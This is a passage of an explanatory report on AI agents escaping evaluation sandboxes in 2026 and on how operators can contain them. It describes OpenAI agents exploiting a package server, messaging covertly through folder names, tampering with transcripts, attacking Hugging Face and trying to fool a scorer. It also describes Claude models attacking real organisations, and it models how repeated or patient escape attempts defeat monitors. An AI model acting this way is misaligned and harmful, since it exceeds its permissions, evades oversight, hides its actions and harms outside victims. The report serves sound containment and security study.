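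Giving the models a way to report flaws in the sandbox also reduced breakout attempts by 7 to 33 percentage points. Some agents may have tried to get out partly because they had no approved way to deal with an obstacle.

Anthropic then combined the rules and reporting tools with auto mode, a filter that checks each command before it runs. Misaligned use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. If each model ran 1,700 independent scenarios, a model with zero cases could still have a true rate of almost 0.2% in similar scenarios.

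The rules work only if the agent follows them. Siren shows that current models usually do when they are trying to finish somebody else's task. The filter is more relevant for an agent with a goal of its own because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, though the agent could look for commands that the filter wrongly approves. According to Anthropic, none of these measures replaces correctly configuring and patching the sandbox itself.

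## Which boundaries failed when AI agents reached real systems in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's agents got out through a package server they were allowed to use, and Anthropic's got out through an internet connection left open by mistake. Neither company reports a broken hypervisor. Some of OpenAI's agents used a kernel flaw to leave a container, but only after their attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was over.

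### How OpenAI isolated its agents

In July OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark of 898 tasks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent worked in its own container inside a VM, with no direct internet access. OpenAI let the agents fetch the software packages they needed from Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI ran inside its research network. Because Artifactory could connect to the internet, the agents were offline only as long as it did not forward their other requests.

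### Was the way out an unknown flaw?

OpenAI says the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, and the evidence mostly supports this. From 8 July, agents made the Artifactory server contact outside addresses for them, much as Thompson had done with Capital One's firewall. OpenAI says it worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws, and that Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

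Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also describes agents using Artifactory to get online. But they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation, so their work is not an independent check on whether the flaw was new.

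The failure was also easier to foresee than "previously unknown" suggests. Agents had used the same type of flaw in Artifactory to get online on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents exploited another new flaw to become administrators of the server. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July. It rebuilt Artifactory, revoked the password the agents had shared and blocked the vulnerable functions. On 6 July, the rebuilt server rejected three requests for outside addresses.

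OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC, and an agent reached an outside website roughly three hours later.

OpenAI describes at least four new flaws in Artifactory that agents exploited between 26 June and 13 July. Besides the two that gave them administrator rights and internet access, one let them replace a trusted container image with their own, and one let them run code on the server. The report gives a CVE number only for the image flaw, CVE-2026-66384, which did not give the agents internet access. With this many flaws in one program, fixing each one as it was discovered was unlikely to contain the agents.

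The agents could create folders on Artifactory, so they sent each other messages in the folder names without needing to exploit a flaw. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the server. But it had trained the research model while that board existed, and agents running the model set up a new one within three days.

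### From the container to the virtual machine

On 9 July two agents separately escaped their containers and gained root in the surrounding VM. The second then tried to reach the internet from the VM. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it got around them through Artifactory, a server it was allowed to contact.

OpenAI does not say whether these agents got out of their containers through a kernel flaw, a flaw in the container software or a wrong setting. Wijk and colleagues reproduce a message in which one agent divides a list of components between itself and another. The list includes network, file-sharing and memory devices of the kind a virtual machine monitor simulates, so some agents were probably also looking for a way out of the virtual machine. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report that any agent found one.

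From the VM, agents could also tamper with the record of their own actions. They replaced part of the system that carried out their commands, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. An operator can't fully trust a log if the agent controls the software that supplies its entries. Wijk and colleagues found successful tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had. They believe all of it was small tests, and the preparations were still visible in the transcripts.

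### The attack on Hugging Face

Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had worked out how to calculate the secret that each task asked for, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any secret they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted the secrets and passed.

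The two reports give different accounts of what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had itself taken part in the attack, to sort a sample of 100 agents by main motive. It put about 60 in this group and about 30 in a group looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers had no time to check the sorting closely.

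The agents began with 14 working user credentials that they found in a public dataset on Hugging Face. On 11 July one agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose their own files, including more credentials. Other agents then found a way to run code on the servers, and eventually ran it on 41 of the workers that process datasets.

The agents used Kubernetes credentials and a privileged container to get from these workers to root on a production machine. Ordinary criminals rely on the same two misconfigurations, among others. OpenAI's account of these steps mentions no kernel or hypervisor flaw. The agents went from running code in one container to having administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

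The agents also used a relay outside OpenAI. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left a test application open to anyone, and agents gained root access in its container. Modal says its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". The incident is only slight evidence of the platform's strength, because the agents used the container for its internet connection and had little reason to break out of it.

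Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. The attack had slowed by then because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. OpenAI does not describe any decision to stop them.

### Twelve days to make the connection

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, 12 days after the agents reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and to agents passing messages through Artifactory, but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

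Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's investigators to Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August, reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

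OpenAI has since begun monitoring the models' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and knew what to look for.

### The kernel flaw of 19 July

On 19 July, agents were running code on the Artifactory server, which was in a container. They noticed that the host's Linux kernel had a publicly known flaw (an n-day), CVE-2026-53362. They downloaded an exploit, adapted it and became root on the host. Human researchers have demonstrated many container escapes of this kind.

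According to the technical report, the kernel exploit came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and the attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure contributed nothing to the Hugging Face breach. Willison's timeline lists the exploit before the attack on Hugging Face, which could suggest that the agents needed it to get there.

The alert that day came at 12:03 UTC, almost four hours before the agents used the kernel flaw. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between the alert and that response, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator rights over the cluster. They also created public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal network to the internet, so they could change the network boundary.

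OpenAI then rebuilt the cluster and required a microVM for every workload in the research environment where the agents ran. Putting each agent in a microVM would not by itself have prevented either main failure, because the agents reached the internet through Artifactory, and the kernel flaw defeated Artifactory's container, not an agent's sandbox. OpenAI's decision to remove Artifactory from the environment addressed both failures more directly.

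OpenAI also stopped training the research model on 25 July and has since been adding a second, independent layer of network controls. Staff who receive a serious alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Even so, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on domain-name lookups and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

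### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All six took place in, or in contact with, an environment belonging to Irregular, which builds security tests for AI developers.

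The models were supposed to find a secret on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they did, and they could get online without escaping from anything.

| Model | How it came to attack a real organisation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data |
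| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in a public software registry, expecting the fictional company to install it | The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them, at a security company |
| An internal research model | It could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others | Claude broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real |

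The models got into these organisations through weak passwords, services that required no password and other well-known weaknesses. The earliest runs date from April, about three months before Anthropic noticed them in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed either.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not an escape rate because it leaves out runs in which a model went online without breaking into anything. A review of this size may also have missed some cases.

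Anthropic argues that its incidents, unlike OpenAI's, were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but it is right about the boundary, since OpenAI's agents exploited a new flaw and Anthropic's used an open connection. The comparison is less convincing about behaviour, because Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, but continued anyway.

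Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. It has promised to monitor test transcripts more closely and check its suppliers more strictly. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI incident database entry whose summary is AI-generated, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and reorganised to prevent further breaches.

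Cases involving Meta's and Google's models have also been tied to Irregular. When several AI developers use the same testing company, one wrong setting there can expose all of them, and each may assume that someone else has checked the network. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said the incidents involving Irregular and AISI were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

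### AISI's runs with live internet access

No isolation boundary failed in AISI's tests on the live internet, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. This rate shows how often they went beyond what they were permitted to do when only their instructions and training held them back. It can't be compared with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because most of the models in Anthropic's runs may never have had a working connection.

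### The failures by boundary

| Boundary that failed | Incident | Type of weakness | Time until the operator noticed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package server | OpenAI's agents reach the internet, 8 July | New flaw | 11 days until the alert | OpenAI removed the server from the environment and restricted outbound traffic |
| Container around the agent | OpenAI's agents enter the surrounding VM, 9 July | Not public | At least 10 days | OpenAI required microVMs |
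| Data-processing servers and Kubernetes permissions | Agents take over parts of Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Software flaws, exposed credentials and excessive rights | About two days | Hugging Face replaced credentials and shut the agents out |
| Linux kernel under the package server's container | OpenAI's agents take over a machine in its cluster, 19 July | Known flaw | The same day | OpenAI rebuilt the cluster |
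| Network access in Irregular's tests | Claude models reach three organisations, from April | Setting | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic promised closer monitoring and supplier checks |

### What undisclosed cases could change

The published accounts of these incidents report one broken kernel and no broken hypervisor. The kernel count could be too low, because nobody has said how agents got from their containers into the surrounding VMs on 9 July. If they used a flaw in the guest's kernel, the count would be at least two.

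Neither company's models escaped a hypervisor, but this is weak evidence that hypervisors can hold such agents, because the models had easier ways to get online.

Other incidents have probably gone unreported or unnoticed. Anthropic found its cases only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face had gone public. If an agent escapes but stays inside its developer's own network, there is no outside victim to report it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, but doesn't say how many crossed an isolation boundary.

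More misconfigurations like Anthropic's would add little new information. A single confirmed hypervisor escape by an agent would matter much more, especially if the host was fully patched and the agent found the flaw itself.

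## Does the record of human attackers carry over to AI agents?

The record of human attackers shows which parts of a sandbox tend to fail, and an AI agent can exploit the same flaws. The record is much less useful for predicting how often an agent would escape. An agent starts with access that a human attacker has to gain, but its operator has far more control over it than a company has over an intruder. An agent whose goals diverge from its users' may also do serious harm without escaping.

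### What an agent gets without an attack

Human attackers spend much of their effort getting in. The attackers with the ESXi toolkit had probably broken into a company's VPN and taken over an administrator's account before they could try to leave a VM. An AI agent only has to get out, because its operator already lets it run code inside the container. Marchand and colleagues describe this access as "granted by design".

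Some known flaws are more dangerous with an agent than with an ordinary intruder. Kim's three KVM escapes all require root in the guest. Someone who has just taken over a web server would still have to get root, but an agent already has it if its operator gave it root to install software.

Human attacks also depend on scarce skilled labour, whereas an agent can make many attempts at little expense. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that about 4,000 flaws published in 2025 were rated critical, but the US government added only about 240 flaws that year to its list of those under attack. The essay attributes most of this 17-fold gap to attackers' lack of time. That probably goes too far, because a critical rating doesn't guarantee a working exploit or a victim worth attacking. But if lack of time explains even part of the gap, an operator who runs 1,000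 copies of a capable agent can't rely on the agents being too short of time to attack.

Language models have also learned from much of the published research on security flaws. A human specialist may spend years on one hypervisor, while a model can try known weaknesses in the kernel, the container software and the network settings in a single session. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) suggested keeping such knowledge from a confined AI by withholding cybersecurity books and manuals for the software it ran on, since its researchers would control everything it learned. Developers now train general-purpose models on vast amounts of public text, so an operator who rents one can't remove that knowledge.

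A useful agent needs network access, tools and credentials, and any of these can let it escape without a new exploit. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which OpenAI was testing its o1 model on a security exercise. The model scanned the network, found a Docker control interface left exposed on the test machine, and used it to start containers and read protected files.

Many agents also run behind weaker boundaries than the big cloud companies use. Those companies typically run hosted models' code in microVMs or gVisor, according to Marchand and colleagues, but much open-source agent software uses ordinary Docker containers for speed and compatibility.

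### What the operator controls

The record for general-purpose products overstates the risk from a sandbox stripped down for one kind of work. A browser has to open any website and a cloud company has to run whatever its customers bring, but an agent's operator can choose the software in the sandbox and remove what the task doesn't need. Many of the flaws in the record were in parts that an operator could leave out, such as io_uring, nested virtualisation and Firecracker's PCI support.

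An agent's operator can also record every command the agent runs and often the model's written reasoning, while a company rarely sees an intruder's plans. Software outside the sandbox has to keep these records, or the agent may alter them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Switching off an agent is also easier than removing a human intruder. The agent's commands run in the sandbox, but the model that chooses them normally runs on separate servers, so the operator can stop it from producing further commands even after an escape. But this doesn't stop programs that the agent has already started elsewhere, and an agent with internet access might find another model to direct them.

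Failed exploits also help the operator, because they often crash the sandbox. In Marchand and colleagues' longer runs, the crash came at a median of 11% of the way through the attempt. An operator who treats a crash as an alarm could therefore catch many agents before they have tried much else.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compares AI attackers and defenders in contests where teams attack each other's machines while keeping their own services running. When a defence counted as a success only if the service stayed available, the paper found no statistically significant difference between how often defenders succeeded and how often attackers got in. The paper interprets this as near-parity, but there may have been too few contests to detect a difference. An agent's operator should have an easier task than these defenders, because it can usually pause the agent without serious harm, which a hospital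 can't do with its patient records.

### Who gains when models find more flaws?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before an agent does. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect this to favour defenders in the long run. They compare language models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program many random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but developers now routinely use them to secure important software. The researchers warn that attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly, and that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless".

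Anthropic has a commercial interest in this optimistic forecast, but some independent evidence supports the defensive half. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source code for flaws. The partners announced in April 2026 included Broadcom, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, which together make or support most of the isolation software in common use. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the companies that had access with Chinese and Russian technology companies that did not. Those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

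Mosk also found that the share of these companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the companies disclosed more flaws. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but it doesn't show that attackers achieved less. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

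*Vulnerabilities and exploits* agrees with Anthropic about finding flaws but disputes the forecast for exploiting them. Its argument starts from the overlap between the flaws that defenders and attackers find. If defenders have found only 5% of the flaws in a program, about 95% of those an attacker finds independently will be unknown to defenders. The essay's guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it examined. Only 20% to 30% of an independent attacker's finds would then be unknown to defenders. The share would probably be even lower for an attacker with the same model, because both sides would tend to find the same flaws.

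The essay argues that writing exploits and breaking into live systems still favour attackers. Organisations install fixes slowly, and each delay helps an AI that can turn a published fix into an exploit. The author expects break-ins by AI to remain a problem long after new flaws become scarce. This part of the argument matters most for containment, because an agent trying to escape is attacking a live system.

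Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, instead predicted that attackers would gain more in the short term, though a coordinated effort could eventually reverse their advantage. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) notes that if the best models remain expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford to check all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part.

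The cost problem is less serious for a small sandbox such as Firecracker than for a whole company. Anthropic's thousand searches of the much larger OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so a well-funded operator could afford to search Firecracker and KVM thoroughly after every significant change. Smaller organisations may not be able to. The blog post *Mythos and the Shrinking Patch Window* predicts that major software makers will become safer while hospitals, small vendors and companies with ageing software fall further behind. An agent running on one of those companies' old servers would face a much weaker boundary than the same agent in a major cloud.

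### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose that each attempt to escape succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success (p = 0.001), the probability that at least one of 1,200 attempts succeeds is about 70%. That is roughly the number of OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July 2026. To keep that probability below 1%, the operator would need a sandbox that holds each attempt's chance of success below about 1 in 120,000. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 360,000 attempts without a success, at the usual 95% confidence level.

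This calculation assumes that nobody interferes. Now suppose that the agent makes one attempt at a time, that the operator detects each failed attempt with probability q, and that detection stops the agent for good. After each attempt there are three possibilities:

- The agent escapes, with probability p.
- The attempt fails and the operator detects it, with probability (1 − p)q.
- The attempt fails unnoticed, and the agent tries again.

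The third outcome only returns the agent to where it started, so the chance of escaping before detection depends on the other two:

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the agent has about a 9% chance of escaping, even if it can keep trying forever. The operator usually stops it despite missing 99 of every 100 failures, because failures are far more common than successes. The chance of escape falls to about 1% if the operator detects one failure in ten, and rises to 50% if the operator detects only one in a thousand.

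The 9% assumes that the operator responds immediately. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs 334 minutes after the alert. If an agent made one attempt a minute during a delay that long, it would have a 28% chance of escaping after the operator had noticed it, which would raise the total probability of escape from 9% to about 35%. When hundreds of agents try at once, the operator may detect one failure too late to stop the others, and the probability of escape is closer to 70%.

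Restarting an agent is as harmful as responding slowly. If an operator keeps stopping the agent and starting a fresh copy without changing anything, each copy has a separate 9% chance of escaping. After ten copies, the probability that at least one has escaped is about 61%.

### Why dependence changes the results

Real attempts are rarely independent, because copies of one model tend to try the same approaches and they attack the same software. The table keeps each attempt's chance of success at 0.001 and the overall detection rate at 1%, but varies how the attempts are related. The last column assumes the agents can keep trying until they escape or the operator detects them.

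| Assumption | At least one success in 1,200 attempts | Escape before detection |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 70% | 9% |
| One sandbox in 100 has a flaw the agent can exploit, and there each attempt succeeds 10% of the time | 1% | 0.9% |
| An escape takes three steps, each with a 10% chance per try, and agents keep the steps they have completed | Over 99% | 77% |
| The monitor catches one agent in 100 at its first failure and never notices the others | 70% | 99% |

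In the second row, most sandboxes have no flaw that the agent can exploit, so further attempts don't help it, and any one sandbox will probably hold. But if thousands of operators use the same software, they share any flaw in it, and a single flaw could expose all of their sandboxes at once.

The third row shows the danger of letting agents share progress. A lone agent that must complete all three steps in one attempt succeeds once in a thousand tries. If each agent can start where the last one stopped, the group needs about 30 tries on average. OpenAI's agents could share progress this way through their message board.

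The fourth row applies to a monitor with a consistent blind spot. If an agent happens to use a method the monitor can't detect, repeating it doesn't make the agent more likely to be caught. An average detection rate of 1% can therefore mean a 9% chance of escape if the misses are random, or near-certain escape if they come from a consistent blind spot.

Marchand and colleagues' results suggest that the value of repeated attempts depends on the flaw. For one planted weakness, nearly all the successful attempts were of similar length, so an agent needed to work for a certain time and many short attempts would have achieved little. For another, successful attempts ranged from short to very long, so extra attempts were more useful. To estimate the risk, an operator has to test repeated attempts on the same sandbox as well as single attempts on many sandboxes, and has to let some of the agents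 share notes.

### An agent that waits

The arithmetic describes an agent that keeps trying. One with goals of its own might try rarely, and only when it expects to succeed.

Babcock and colleagues considered this possibility in 2017, starting from the theory that an advanced AI with almost any goal would also try to preserve itself and gain resources, because both help with most goals. Such a system would have reason to falsify its safety tests, tamper with monitoring, hide dormant copies of itself in firmware and avoid attention until it was confident it could escape. The theory is unproven, but they suggest that if it is false, it can still be treated as an upper bound on how difficult such a system would be to contain. OpenAI's agents tampered with their transcripts, which makes some of this behaviour plausible without the theory, though they apparently did it to do well on their tasks.

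An agent that waits for a good opportunity to escape makes the operator's record look better than it is, because a year without attempts is no evidence about the strength of the sandbox. The agent may act when a kernel flaw is public and the operator has not yet installed the fix. If it makes only one attempt, with a 50% chance of success, detecting failures can't lower that risk, because the operator would detect a failure only after the attempt had been made.

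Waiting is harder for an agent than for a spy because many operators delete the sandbox after each task, along with any notes or tools the agent left there. An agent that waits would need somewhere lasting to store its plans, or have to rely on other copies of the same model to reach the same decision. Copies could do that without communicating, since they would reason from similar evidence. They might all behave well for months and then all act in response to the same public announcement.

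Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that such an agent is safe, because models often suspect a test, as Anthropic's did in Siren. Disconnecting the machine from every network doesn't solve this. Babcock and colleagues point out that an isolated AI could still corrupt the test results, interfere with the monitors and alter the hardware. The people who read those results might then decide to release it.

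### Harm through permitted access

An agent can do harm without crossing a boundary, even when the kernel and the hypervisor work correctly. A coding agent can add a hidden weakness to the program it is asked to write, and users will then install that program outside the sandbox. An agent that handles a company's email can forward a confidential document to someone it is allowed to contact. An agent that helps with research can report false results.

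Human attackers also exploit access that a system has already granted. Thompson reached Capital One's data using rights the bank had given its firewall. But an outside attacker has to steal such rights, while an agent is given them to do its work. Agents may therefore be more comparable to employees who abuse their positions than to hackers who escape sandboxes, and we can learn little about such employees from the record of broken hypervisors.

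Agents often do more than they are asked, even without hostile intent. In a survey of 39 papers on the security of coding agents, Rashidi cites a study that found harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions. None of the access-control papers in the survey addressed this problem. The figure doesn't measure hostile behaviour, but it suggests that agents often have much wider permissions than their tasks need, and a hostile agent could use the excess.

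Lists of forbidden commands are a poor defence. Rashidi describes an experiment in which a language model looked for ways round 1,709 such lists from GitHub and tested them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps, depending on the type of workaround. The lists in language sandboxes such as vm2 had the same weakness.

Other designs limit the harm an agent can do with its permissions. One system in Rashidi's survey gives an agent a separate permission for each part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished. Another groups the agent's actions so that the operator can undo them, and in its developers' own tests it reversed every change it tried to. The operator can restore a deleted file this way but can't take back a sent email or a stolen password, so the operator still has to approve or block whatever leaves the sandbox.

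All the enforcement systems in the survey also depend on the honesty of whoever writes the rules. That honesty becomes doubtful when a company lets agents write its software and configure its servers, because an agent that can edit the rules for another agent's sandbox doesn't need to break out of its own.

### How far should operators rely on isolation?

Several recent publications favour stronger boundaries. *Core Collapse*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argues that attackers have a structural advantage and that defenders can't install fixes faster than AI can produce exploits. It concludes that the defender's best option is to make attacks harder with stronger boundaries. Its mathematical model is conceptual and uses quantities that nobody can measure directly, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos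 Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) expects defenders to win "eventually, probably", perhaps after a few years of constant attacks. In the meantime, it recommends putting tightly controlled layers around systems that are hard to patch and giving each part of a larger system only the access it needs.

The layers have to be the right kind. The UK's NCSC, which Marchand and colleagues cite, recommends at least a hypervisor, and a container inside the VM to remove unneeded privileges.

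Babcock and colleagues also wanted several dissimilar layers, together with tripwires, which are monitors that shut the AI down when they detect something suspicious. The three-step case in the table shows why they wanted both, since layers without good detection mostly just delay the agent. If each step is a layer and the operator detects only 1% of the agent's failed attempts, an agent that can keep its progress gets through all three layers 77% of the time. If tripwires between the layers detect half of the failed attempts, the probability drops to 0.6%.

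Tripwires depend on people acting on their warnings. Babcock and colleagues worried that developers would ignore or disable a monitor that seemed to raise false alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff did something similar in June 2026, when they traced a warning to the agents but advised that the evaluation could continue.

Babcock and colleagues did not think that isolation would be enough in the long run. They searched the CVE catalogue and found that every major sandbox and virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. They saw no reason to believe that any of these products could contain an AI more intelligent than people. They saw containment as a way to test such a system while researchers worked on making its goals safe. The search alone doesn't prove that every product would fail, since a critical flaw in one layer may not let an attacker through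 the next. But nothing in the record since 2017 suggests that new flaws have stopped appearing.

Babcock and colleagues classed ordinary sandboxes, virtual machines and firewalls as "light" containment, suitable for weaker systems. "Heavy" containment would, for example, restrict a system to answering a few yes-or-no questions, so that it could neither attack a network nor manipulate the people reading its answers. A coding agent restricted in this way could not write code. They expected developers in a competitive field to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind.
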